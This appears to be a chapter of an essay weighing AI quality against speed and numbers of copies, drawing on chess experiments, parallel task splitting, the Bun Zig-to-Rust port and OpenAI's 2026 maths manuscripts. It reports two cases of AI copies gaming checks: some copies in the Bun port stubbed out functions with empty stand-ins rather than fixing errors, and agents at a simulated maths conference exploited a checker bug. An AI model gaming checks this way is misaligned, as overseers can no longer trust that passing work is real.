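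Quality may have its largest advantage over speed in choosing what to try. Suppose a discovery takes ten steps, each with ten plausible options, of which one is right. A researcher who learns whether she was right only after the tenth step has ten billion sequences to try. A colleague with better judgment, who can immediately rule out five wrong options at each step, has about ten million. The better judgment is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in speed, or a millionfold increase if the discovery takes twenty steps.

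If the researcher can check each step as she goes, she needs at most 100 attempts and her colleague 50, so her colleague's better judgment only doubles the speed. This fits Bostrom's view of which problems a loose collective could not solve. It also gives one reason why large human organisations succeed, since they mostly take on work they can check piece by piece.

### An exchange rate between quality and numbers

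Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who models how AI could speed up its own development, has tried to put quality and numbers on a single scale. In an online discussion of his model, a reader objected that the smartest AI systems might soon make advances that no number of human researchers could make in the same time. Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from better thinking. To account for this, he estimates how many extra researchers would be worth as much as a small improvement in ability, then repeats the estimate for each further improvement.

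He illustrated the method with round numbers. A standard deviation measures how much people vary, and about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average. Suppose that either raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation or tripling their number makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If every further standard deviation has the same effect, the gains multiply.

| Rise in ability, in standard deviations | Equivalent increase in the number of researchers | Pace of progress |
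|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 9 times | 2.25 times |
| 4 | 81 times | 5.1 times |
| 5.7 | about 500 times | 10 times |

The last row comes from solving 1.5^*n* = 10, which gives *n* ≈ 5.7, and 3^5.7 is a little over 500. On these numbers, the pace of progress grows as the number of researchers to the power 0.37, since 3^0.37 ≈ 1.5. Economists call this power the parallelization exponent. At this value, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by about 29%.

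Davidson does not believe that 500 times as many average people would match a super-genius, and says that perhaps no number of them could. The computer scientist Prasad Tadepalli has objected that no number of first-year students equals a leading researcher. Davidson calls it "unrealistic in the extreme" to assume that adding literal copies keeps helping at a constant rate, but most of the "copies" in his model stand for better thinking. The model converts ability into numbers, then assumes that greater numbers help without limit. Davidson considers both steps unrealistic but hopes that their errors roughly cancel out.

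That defence is arithmetically consistent. If each standard deviation of ability makes progress 1.5 times as fast, ability that is 5.7 standard deviations higher makes it ten times as fast, whatever label the model uses for the steps in between. But it doesn't follow that 500 times as many average copies would have the same effect. The comparison with three times as many researchers came from a small change near today's conditions, and it may fail long before the table's last row.

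The assumption that every step is equally large also lacks evidence at the top of the ability range. If research ability follows a bell curve, only about one researcher in 150 million would be 5.7 standard deviations above the average, and the world has roughly ten million researchers. The reader who questioned Davidson expected the steps to get larger, arguing that a mind that had read and understood the whole internet would approach every field from a new direction and might easily make many discoveries that nobody before it could have made. Davidson thought comparing the best researcher with the tenth best could test this. If the gap in output between them were about as large as the gap between the best and the median, the steps would be getting larger near the top.

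Davidson's own estimates show how uncertain the steps are. The central figures in his model imply that progress becomes four times as fast for every tenfold increase in effective training compute, a measure that also counts better algorithms. He then combined a survey of AI researchers on what a laboratory full of top experts could achieve with an estimate of how much training separates weaker experts from stronger ones, and got a factor of only 2.2. After three tenfold increases, the first figure gives a 64-fold speed-up and the second about 11-fold. He conceded that he might have given better thinking too much weight. He also doubted the lower figure, because it would make doubling a model's training less useful than running twice as many copies.

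It is also unclear what a standard deviation of ability measures. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that no single number can sum it up without arbitrary choices. Two equally reasonable ways of weighting the tasks could rank the same systems very differently. They expect AI to combine superhuman performance on some tasks with errors that few people would make.

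Among human researchers, good memory, sound judgment and technical skill may often go together, so one scale can summarise them fairly well. An AI could be ten standard deviations above average in memory and below average in judgment. Another standard deviation of "ability" would then have no clear meaning, unlike in chess, where ratings are based on the results of games. Quality superintelligence can still be defined, because a system that outperformed people on every kind of task would be better under any weighting. But the lack of a common scale makes it hard to say how much better, and Davidson's chain depends on that number.

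Whether numbers can replace ability depends on whether an average researcher is merely unlikely to reach an insight or unable to reach it. Suppose a genius has a one-in-ten chance of a certain insight in a year, and an average researcher has a one-in-a-million chance. About 105,000 average researchers working independently would then have the same chance as the genius, if someone recognised the insight when it came. If an average researcher has no chance, a billion of them would have none either. Observers could watch a thousand researchers fail for a century and still not know which case they were in.

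## What more thinking time and more players buy in chess

In chess, people can measure how far extra time or extra players make up for weaker play. Organisers decide how long each side may think, several people can play one side as a team, and a win counts the same however it was achieved. Players also never have to wait for outside events, such as a cell culture growing or a customer replying, so a faster thinker gets the full benefit of speed.

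### One scale for time, numbers and skill

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Against an opponent rated *d* points lower, a player can expect to average

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game. With equal ratings, that is half a point. A 70-point lead means scoring about 60%, a 200-point lead 76%, and a 400-point lead 91%. If doubling a player's thinking time lets her score 60% against an opponent who used to be her equal, the extra time is worth about 70 points. The same calculation works for a team or an improved program.

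*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts a beginner's chess rating at about 800, an average player's at 1500, and the highest any person has reached at 2882. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) puts a good club player at 1600, a master at 2200 and a contender for the world championship at 2800, and lists the chess program Stockfish 16 at 3544. Ratings for people and programs are only roughly comparable, because top programs' ratings now come almost entirely from games against each other.

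### What engines gain from a doubling

A chess program, or engine, examines possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. Running an engine twice as fast has the same effect as giving it twice as long to think.

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson ran some of the earliest experiments on search depth with Belle, a chess computer he had helped to build. He set up 20-game matches between versions that differed only in how many plies, or moves by one side, they looked ahead. The four-ply version beat the three-ply version by 16 points to 4, which implies a gap of about 240 Elo points. Thompson's rule of thumb was 250 points per ply. If each extra ply takes about 5.5 times as much work, or two and a half doublings, that comes to about 100 points per doubling. In a larger experiment, the gains began to shrink once Belle's rating passed about 2000.

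Later engines gained less from extra thinking time. In *Computer Chess Strength*, jack512 asked an engine forum whether Thompson's 100 points still held. A veteran member replied that doubling the time typically brought 50 to 70 points, on "a decreasing scale".

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a LessWrong forum post, shows how steep the decrease can be. Its author repeatedly matched Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, against a version with half as much time. The table groups the 12 halvings into three blocks of four, each of which cuts the computation by a factor of 16.

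| Positions examined per move | Change in rating | Average loss per halving |
|---|---|---|
| From 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 to 3205 | 24 |
| From 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3205 to 2802 | 101 |
| From 68,000 to 4,300 | 2802 to 1903 | 225 |

The individual steps are noisy. One halving lowered the rating by 175 points, while the halvings on either side lowered it by 53 and 86. The author played only 100 games for the first step, so that result is uncertain by tens of points, and raised the number to 1,000 only in the second half of the experiment. But the overall pattern is far too strong to be noise. The usual figure of 50 to 70 points applies to one stretch of a curve that is much steeper at low speeds and much flatter at high ones.

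The post also compares extra speed with better software. It estimates that Stockfish 8, running on an ordinary home computer from 1997, would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion at the time. The programs people ran on home computers didn't reach that level until about 2006. Better software therefore gave as much improvement as roughly ten years of hardware progress, during which computers became many times faster.

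### Draws and diminishing returns

The Elo gain from longer search can shrink because the engine finds fewer improvements, or because both sides already play so well that the game ends in a draw whatever the extra search finds. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Kai Laskos, a member of an engine forum, published results that help to separate these explanations. Laskos played 13 matches of the engine Houdini 3 against itself, always letting one side examine twice as many positions as the other, and recorded wins, losses and draws.

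| Positions per move for the two sides | Elo gain | Draws | Wins per loss | Gain with draws left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 303 | 16% | 11.0 | 416 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | 179 | 33% | 5.8 | 305 |
| 1 million against 512,000 | 115 | 51% | 4.8 | 273 |
| 16.4 million against 8.2 million | 68 | 67% | 3.9 | 234 |

The last column excludes draws from the Elo calculation. From the top row to the bottom, the ordinary gain falls by 78%, while the gain without draws falls by 44%. So extra search brings diminishing returns, but draws make the decline look much steeper. Over the last four doublings, the stronger side kept winning about four games for every one it lost.

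But leaving out draws overcorrects, because in some drawn games there is no better move for the faster side to find, no matter how fast it is. A player who has almost solved a problem has little left to gain, which is different from being unable to make progress.

Laskos fitted a curve to his results and estimated that a perfect player would be rated about 4,810 to 4,870, some 1,700 points above Houdini. Another forum member added up the gains from Laskos's simpler formula and got about 4,540 to 4,590. Both formulas roughly fit the measured gains, but they differ by about 300 points when extended far beyond the data.

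Today's best engines are much closer to perfect play. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, claims that they gain "almost 0 elo" from doubling their thinking time, and suggests that the gain would be larger on a bigger board or under rules without draws, but gives no measurements. One commenter points out that if doubling the time added nothing, one could keep halving it forever without weakening the engine. The claim can therefore only be true where engines already play almost perfectly. Engine games end in draws so often that tournament organisers have started them from positions that favour one side.

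### What people gain from more time

Thinking time affects people differently than it affects engines, because people examine far fewer positions. Stockfish 8 played like a strong club player when it examined 4,300 positions a move, but a strong club player examines only a tiny fraction of that number. Human players rely heavily on recognising familiar patterns, which takes seconds. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much looking ahead, which is slower, adds.

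In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared games that the same grandmasters had played at different speeds. They used a computer to count blunders, which they defined as moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the best one available. According to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, the grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves when they had about three minutes a move, and 6.85 when they had less than 30 seconds. At 40 moves a game, that is one blunder every five games at the slower speed and one every four games, or slightly fewer, at the faster speed.

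Chabris and Hearst considered this a substantial loss. Gobet replied that a 36.5% increase is modest for a more than sixfold cut in time, and that it should have been much larger if players relied mainly on looking ahead. He also noted that their method catches only blunders, while top players often lose by accumulating small errors. This weakness also affects his own argument, because small errors may increase faster than blunders when players hurry.

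According to Gobet, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot said that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Fifteen minutes is 180 times as long as five seconds, or about seven and a half doublings. If de Groot was right, an amateur who thought 180 times faster would still have understood the position less well after five seconds than Euwe did.

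Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, reported that Kasparov was only slightly weaker when he played about six strong opponents at once than in normal tournament games. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, question the word "slightly", since a drop of 100 rating points would have taken him from first place in the world to about tenth. If playing six opponents left Kasparov a sixth of his usual time for each game, a 100-point drop works out to about 39 points per doubling of thinking time.

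Players who are good at slow chess are mostly good at fast chess too. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) found that results in blitz tournaments, where each player has about five minutes for the whole game, could account for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings, although blitz allows less than 5% of the normal time. However, van Harreveld and colleagues found that differences in skill predict results less well as time limits tighten, both on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. Both findings can be true if hurrying leaves the order of players much the same but narrows the gaps between them. In that case, strong players gain more from extra time than weak ones do.

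In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed 12.49 million online games to study how players decide when to think. They had Stockfish choose a move in each position twice, once after a very shallow search and once after a deep one, and measured the value of thinking by how much better the second move was. In ten-minute games, players spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when thinking could raise their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it could add nothing. Stronger players matched their time to the value of thinking more closely, though the difference was modest. Weaker players may therefore waste more of any extra time, but the researchers did not measure how much doubling the time would raise a player's rating.

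Records of thinking time from ordinary games can badly mislead anyone trying to measure how much extra time improves play. In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, Regan (2025) rates the quality of moves by comparing them with an engine's. Among players rated 2000 to 2200, moves made within ten seconds rated 3235, better than any human champion's, while moves that took 10 to 15 minutes rated only 1235. The players moved quickly when the best move was obvious and slowly when they were in trouble, so the gap doesn't mean that thinking made them worse. In *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*, Collins describes a related finding by Ashton Anderson and colleagues that the difficulty of a position can predict errors better than either the player's skill or the time available.

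Comparing whole games at different time limits avoids most of this problem. Regan finds that play in rapid games, which allow about 25 minutes for 60 moves, is 240 points weaker than in standard games, which allow 150 minutes. Play in five-minute blitz is 575 points weaker than in standard games. Each figure has an error of about 25 points. Play therefore improves by about 144 points per doubling of time between blitz and rapid, and by about 93 between rapid and standard.

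These are the closest we have to a human figure, but they are not a sound estimate of Elo per doubling, because they come from lecture slides and measure the quality of moves rather than who wins. In an earlier article, *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018), Regan gave a preliminary figure of 280 to 290 points for the same rapid time limit. He also found no decline when Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, played rapid tiebreak games in his title match, although the uncertainty was 190 points either way.

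Official blitz and rapid ratings can't be used to measure how much extra time improves play, because everyone in a blitz tournament has to hurry, and Elo ratings measure only differences between players. A good experiment would pair evenly matched people and give one twice as long as the other, over thousands of games, at several time limits and skill levels. In *humans versus computers*, ozziejoe asked a forum what such an experiment would find, but the replies contained only impressions. One player thought he improved with more time up to about 20 minutes per game, but did not know what to do with any more than that.

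### A club player at 10,000 times the speed

Suppose an average player, rated 1500, could think 10,000 times faster while her opponents stayed at normal speed. She would have about 13.3 doublings of thinking time, since 2^13.3 is about 10,000. The table shows what her rating would be under different assumptions.

| Assumed gain per doubling | Total gain | New rating | Expected score against a 2800 player |
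|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points, as for engines | 660 | 2160 | 2.5% |
| 70 points, as for engines | 930 | 2430 | 11% |
| 93 points, Regan's step from rapid to standard | 1,230 | 2730 | 40% |
| Regan's figures, with the gain continuing to fall | 370 | 1870 | 0.5% |

At the usual engine rate, she would become a strong master or close to one but would still lose to a world champion. To reach 2800, she would need to think about 390,000 times faster at 70 points per doubling, or about 67 million times faster at 50 points. The last row assumes that each doubling adds about 17% fewer points than the one before, the same decline as between Regan's two steps. With that decline, even unlimited time would add only about 400 points. Two steps are far too few to determine a curve, so the table's wide range mostly reflects how uncertain the rate is.

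Even at the engine rates, thinking 10,000 times faster would let her win between 46 and 211 points for every point she lost to her old 1500-rated rivals. This is because a constant rating gain per doubling of thinking time makes the ratio of points won to points lost rise as a power of thinking time. The exponent is about 0.42 at 50 rating points per doubling and 0.58 at 70.

A human probably would not keep improving at a constant rate, however. Regan's data cover only five doublings, from five minutes a game to two and a half hours, and the example adds 13 more. She would have about 17 days of continuous thought for each move. An engine can use that time to search deeper without losing its place, but a person has to keep the imagined position in her head. After the first hour or two, she would probably be going over the same few lines. If she misjudges a type of endgame, she will still misjudge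 it at the end of a longer calculation. The findings on time pressure also suggest that a 1500-rated player would use extra time less well than the strong players who supplied much of the evidence.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, comes closest to a real test of extra thinking time. But those players spent only a small part of the time thinking, and they could consult books and move the pieces around on a board as they thought.

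The example also leaves out learning. At her new speed, a standard game would give her 25,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. If she spent them studying chess, she might improve by hundreds of points, apart from any gain from calculating longer. Many adults study for decades without becoming masters, so this would not guarantee her success either. But experiments on thinking time leave out this kind of learning, so they test only part of what a fast mind could do.

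### One champion against the world

Extra processors are a chess engine's equivalent of extra players. The forum thread *SMP SF Formula* quotes a test in which Stockfish on eight processor threads played a copy of itself on one. The eight-thread copy won 476 games, lost 3 and drew 521, a gain of about 179 rating points, or 60 per doubling of threads. In a companion test by the developers, a single thread given eight times as long gained about 218 points. Extra threads therefore gained most of what extra time did, but an engine's threads cooperate far more closely than people can, because they constantly share their findings through a common memory.

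Human crowds have done less well. In 1999 Kasparov played an online game against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Each side had a day for every move, and the World played the move with the most votes. Microsoft, which hosted the game, appointed four young experts to recommend moves. The most influential was Irina Krush, then 15, who worked with strong players on a public forum and organised their analysis. Participants could also use chess engines, which by then were good at tactics but often misjudged endgames. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

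Most of the quality of the World's play came from a small group that analysed deeply, rather than from 50,000 independent players of average strength. For much of the game the voters followed Krush's advice. Late in the endgame, one of her recommendations did not reach the website in time, and the voters chose a different move. Kasparov also admitted reading the public forum, where he could see the plans his opponents were discussing. The World made the best player alive work very hard, but it had help from experts and computers.

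In 2025 about 143,000 people played Carlsen on Chess.com, again choosing their moves by vote, with a day for each move. They played freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so that nobody can rely on memorised openings. After 32 moves the World forced a draw by repeatedly checking Carlsen's king. Chess.com prohibits engine help in such games, but it could hardly monitor 143,000 people at home, and by then a free phone program could easily beat Carlsen. The draw may therefore partly reflect the strength of engines. A year earlier, nearly 70,000 people had lost a similar game to the former world champion Viswanathan Anand.

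A single game is weak evidence of a player's rating. A grandmaster rated 2500 can expect to score about 12% against a player rated 2840, which means drawing about one game in four if he never wins. The World's draw with Carlsen is therefore consistent with the World playing as well as a good grandmaster, and many of the voters' advisers may have been that strong individually.

A simple model shows why voting helps less than the size of the crowd suggests. Suppose a position offers two plausible moves, and each voter independently has a 55% chance of choosing the better one. A majority of 1,001 voters will choose correctly about 99.9% of the time. But if the position contains a trap that lowers each voter's chance to 45%, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time. Voting removes random mistakes but makes shared ones almost certain. A crowd of 1500-rated players would probably beat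 a single 1500-rated player easily, but it would still fall for traps that fool most of its members, unless someone who saw further ahead could persuade the others.

### From the board to research and strategy

In some respects, faster thinking probably brings larger gains in chess than elsewhere. The rules never change, both players see the whole position, and a player who calculates correctly knows exactly what position any sequence of five moves will produce. A general or a company director who plans five steps ahead relies on guesses about what rivals know and how they will react, and more calculation cannot correct a false guess. Researchers often have the same difficulty until an experiment gives them new information.

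Near-perfect chess players gain almost nothing from more time because no result is better than a win. Medicine and engineering are nowhere near such a limit, and a researcher who finishes one problem can start on another. The levelling off of the engine curve is therefore poor evidence that extra thinking would soon become useless in science.

Extra time can also be useless because a problem is too hard. Blass imagines a game in which working out who has won takes 24 hours of computation. Engines with two hours would play no better than engines with one, but engines with two days would play far better. Some research problems may be like this, with long periods in which more thought appears to achieve nothing. The gains measured over a few doublings of thinking time would then be a poor guide to the gains from the next ten.

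A rating gain also doesn't convert into a rate of discovery. Someone who scores 60% instead of 50% has gained 70 points, but there is no formula for how many more drugs or theorems the same improvement would yield. The figures apply best to direct contests between rivals with similar information and limited time, such as some kinds of negotiation or cyber conflict, where being slightly better on each move can add up to a reliable advantage.

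Chess players also have to do their own thinking, while researchers can build tools to do it for them. The people who wrote the strongest engines could never have played nearly as well themselves. A 1500-rated programmer with 12 years between games might do better to write an engine than to study chess, which is a small example of what Bostrom calls indirect reach. But her speed alone might not be enough. By AI Impacts' count, engines took about 49 years to progress from human beginner level to a rating above any person's, and they depended throughout on faster computers that other people had built.

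## Tasks that split cleanly across many copies

The 143,000 people who played Carlsen had to agree on a single move each day. If each had played a separate opponent instead, they would have finished 143,000 games in the time of one, without coordinating. Much paid work resembles the separate games, and the case for using many copies to do it is simple.

### When more workers mean more output

Computer scientists call a job embarrassingly parallel if it splits into independent parts that need almost no communication. Suppose a manufacturer wants 10,000 product manuals translated into Portuguese, and one copy of an AI model takes an hour to translate each. Ten thousand copies can finish in about an hour because no translation depends on another. Each copy needs only its own manual and a short list of agreed terms, and the finished files only have to be put in a folder.

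A novel with 40 chapters is harder to divide among 40 copies. Jokes in chapter 3 return in chapter 30, the characters must sound the same throughout, and somebody has to reconcile 40 slightly different styles at the end.

Customer service and document review mostly split cleanly, like the manuals. One customer's refund rarely affects another's, and lawyers who need to sort a million documents can give each copy its own pile. More copies finish sooner but do not sort more accurately. If each copy misfiles 2% of its documents, there will be about 20,000 mistakes whether ten copies do the work or ten thousand.

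Human checking can cancel much of the gain. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each manual can keep up with only 20 copies, so the manufacturer would need 500 reviewers to keep all 10,000 busy. The manufacturer could check only a small sample if an occasional bad manual does little harm.

### Many attempts at one job

Extra copies can also help with a single job if only one of them has to succeed. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, and an attacker may need only one flaw in a program. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

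1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts | 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that almost always fails can become nearly certain to succeed at least once if it makes enough attempts. If each attempt has a small, independent chance *p* of success, a 99% chance of at least one success takes about 4.6/*p* attempts, so the number of attempts needed rises tenfold whenever *p* falls tenfold. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, extra attempts don't help. The formula overstates the gain when copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

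Bradley Brown and colleagues tested the idea in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). They let a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek try each problem in a shortened version of SWE-bench up to 250 times. It solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best system then available solved 43% with one attempt. Two years later, OpenAI reported solving open research problems in single attempts.

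### Picking out the success

If a model makes 500 attempts, each with a *p* = 1% chance of being right, about 5 will be right. Someone who can't tell which ones and picks at random has a 1% chance of choosing a right answer, the same as if the model had made one attempt.

Even a small error rate in the checker matters when correct answers are rare. If it accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, it will pass about 5 of each, so only about half of the accepted answers are right. This share shrinks as *p* falls. At *p* = 0.01%, the developer needs 50,000 attempts to expect 5 correct answers, and the same checker would pass about 500 wrong ones. Harder problems therefore need stricter checkers as well as more attempts.

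Brown and colleagues saw this in mathematics, where they had no automatic checker. With 10,000 attempts per problem, more than 95% of the problems had at least one right answer. But when they chose the most common answer, or the one that another model rated highest, their results stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

Language models are too unreliable for mathematicians to trust their ordinary proofs. One remedy is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, reports the first large-scale test of this method on open problems.

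Checking an answer can also be quicker than finding it. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to translate it into Lean and verify it.

However, Lean checks only the proof written in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team, who found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a different, valid solution. But a person still has to compare the code with the paper before using the Lean check to verify the paper's proof.

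More attempts also raise the chance that one will fool the checker. If one attempt in a thousand exploits a bug in the checking program, as the agents did at the simulated mathematics conference, 5,000 attempts will almost certainly include at least one false success.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript code. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, not counting comments. Its creator wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's Claude made the change in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

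The code was already divided into 1,448 files, and Sumner wanted it translated without any redesign, so a copy could work on one file without knowing much about the others. He first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to expressing Zig's patterns in Rust. Other copies then listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. With these two documents, the copies translating the files had little left to discuss.

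Bun also had a very good checker in its test suite. The suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, so the team could run it unchanged on the new version. On one platform it contained about 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks.

Sumner used about 50 workflows. Typically, one copy in a workflow wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. At most four workflows ran at once, with 16 copies each, so about 64 copies were working at the busiest times.

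Even this job did not split perfectly. About two minutes after the full translation began, the copies were undoing each other's changes because they shared one set of files. Sumner banned the commands responsible and spread the copies over four separate sets. Later, some parts of the program had circular dependencies. Resolving these exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided up by package. Some copies replaced functions with empty stand-ins instead of fixing the errors, until Sumner tightened the reviewers' instructions.

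He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, which makes the copies about 33 times faster in wall-clock time. The time saved seems to have come mainly from their number and from their working day and night, not from each copy working faster than an engineer. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year, while 64 copies running for 11 days would put in nearly 17,000. This comparison slightly understates each copy's speed, because half of the copies were reviewing and a slow disk sometimes froze the machine for minutes. At list prices, using the model would have cost about $165,000, or roughly $10 per copy-hour.

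Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their output and changing their instructions. He compared much of the new code with the old by hand, confirmed that the tests were really running, and decided when to adopt the result. All the tests passed, yet the team has since found and fixed 19 faults that the translation introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

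The estimate of a year comes from an employee of the company that sells the model, and nobody can check it. The new version works well enough for daily use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the installed program of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files, which suggests that the new Bun is running on very many computers. Heavy use is good evidence against common faults but much weaker evidence against rare ones, including security flaws.

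### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company's agents solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems they were given. Experts had failed for decades to solve some of them.

The work could be split up because the problems were separate, so a copy working on geometry needed nothing from one working on probability. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model. If the claim is true, the copies did many different jobs, as with the 10,000 manuals, and the results depended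 little on repeated attempts at the same problem.

The average published result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts used as much on average, the total was about 12,000 hours. One copy would have needed more than 16 months, but 4,000 copies could in principle have finished in an afternoon.

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on it. If the three papers had been independent, the error would have affected only one. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

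Checking has been much slower than writing. At release, 127 of the 372 solved problems had a proof in Lean. By late November, about 42% of the main results did, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries that some unchecked proofs contain serious errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that a proof can pass the check without being new or important. Experts have to judge that, and many of the papers are more than 100 pages long. One mathematician could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

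People also shaped the release. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that somebody edited one of the best-known papers for readability. It is less clear who chose the questions, but several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of them itself, because those questions were so specific or contradicted expert opinion.

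The model's success rate on open problems may not be the 9% that 372 out of 4,000 implies, because the model may have solved others that OpenAI thought too minor to publish, and some of the published proofs may be wrong. OpenAI also has not said which problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish them so that outsiders can see what kinds of problem the model cannot solve.

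OpenAI left out the failures in August too, when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean, and took responsibility for their correctness. Willison noted that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution but did not mention how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

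### Searches for software flaws

Security researchers can divide a large program among many copies, or have several copies examine the same part in different ways. A flaw in one component is usually worth reporting regardless of what the other components contain. Reported flaws are often easy to confirm, because a tester can run the program on an isolated machine and see whether it fails as described.

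The Bun team uses this kind of check. An automatic tool runs around the clock, feeding unusual inputs to the parts of Bun that read code and data, and when something breaks, Claude drafts a repair. By July 2026, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed repairs, which people review before accepting. This is practical only because nobody has to read the other results.

Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI project in which, by OpenAI's count, AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Confirming a flaw does not show that its repair is safe, and a repair protects nobody until the kernel's maintainers accept it and users install it.

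A search can show that a program has flaws but not that none are left, which favours attackers. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and that each of 500 attempts has an independent 1% chance of finding any given one. An attacker who needs a single flaw is practically certain to succeed. Each flaw has about a 99.34% chance of being found, so a defender who has to find all 100 has about a 52% chance (0.9934^100).

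### What competence and money can buy

If one copy can translate a manual, 10,000 copies can translate 10,000 manuals. This requires only that one copy can do the job and that somebody pays for the computing. The copies don't have to cooperate well, and more thinking doesn't have to make any of them wiser. Extrapolating from one worker to many is therefore most reliable for separable work, provided that there are enough jobs worth doing and the results are easy to check.

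Cost may also matter less over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms could cut the computing cost of a given AI task by at least a factor of four each year. After six years at that rate, a job like the Bun port would cost about $40 instead of $165,000. Work that AI can do today would then be cheap for almost everyone, even if models gained no new abilities. They add that the saving would be smaller if much useful work needed larger models, or if attackers and defenders kept outspending each other.

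Cheaper attempts also make some harder problems solvable. With a fixed budget and a good checker, a fourfold fall in the cost of an attempt lets a developer solve problems on which each attempt is only a quarter as likely to succeed. If the cost fell fourfold every year for ten years, the same budget would allow about a million times as many attempts. But Genewein and colleagues think some problems are currently beyond any model or group of agents, even with a very large computing budget.

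As with the researchers who fail for a century, failures alone cannot show whether a problem is one of these, but they limit how large the chance of success can be. If each attempt had a 3/*k* chance of success, all *k* attempts would fail only about 5% of the time. Ten thousand failures therefore suggest that the chance is below about 0.03%.

In August 2026, after the ten advances, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that the company had also tried other major problems without success. He added that it had not spent much on each and had solved none of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar reward (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The following month, OpenAI said it had solved one of them, Navier–Stokes. It used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars' worth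 of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that the company also used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. The swarm also ran on a newer model, so its success does not show that enough copies of the August model could have found the proof.

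## What coordination and similarity among copies cost

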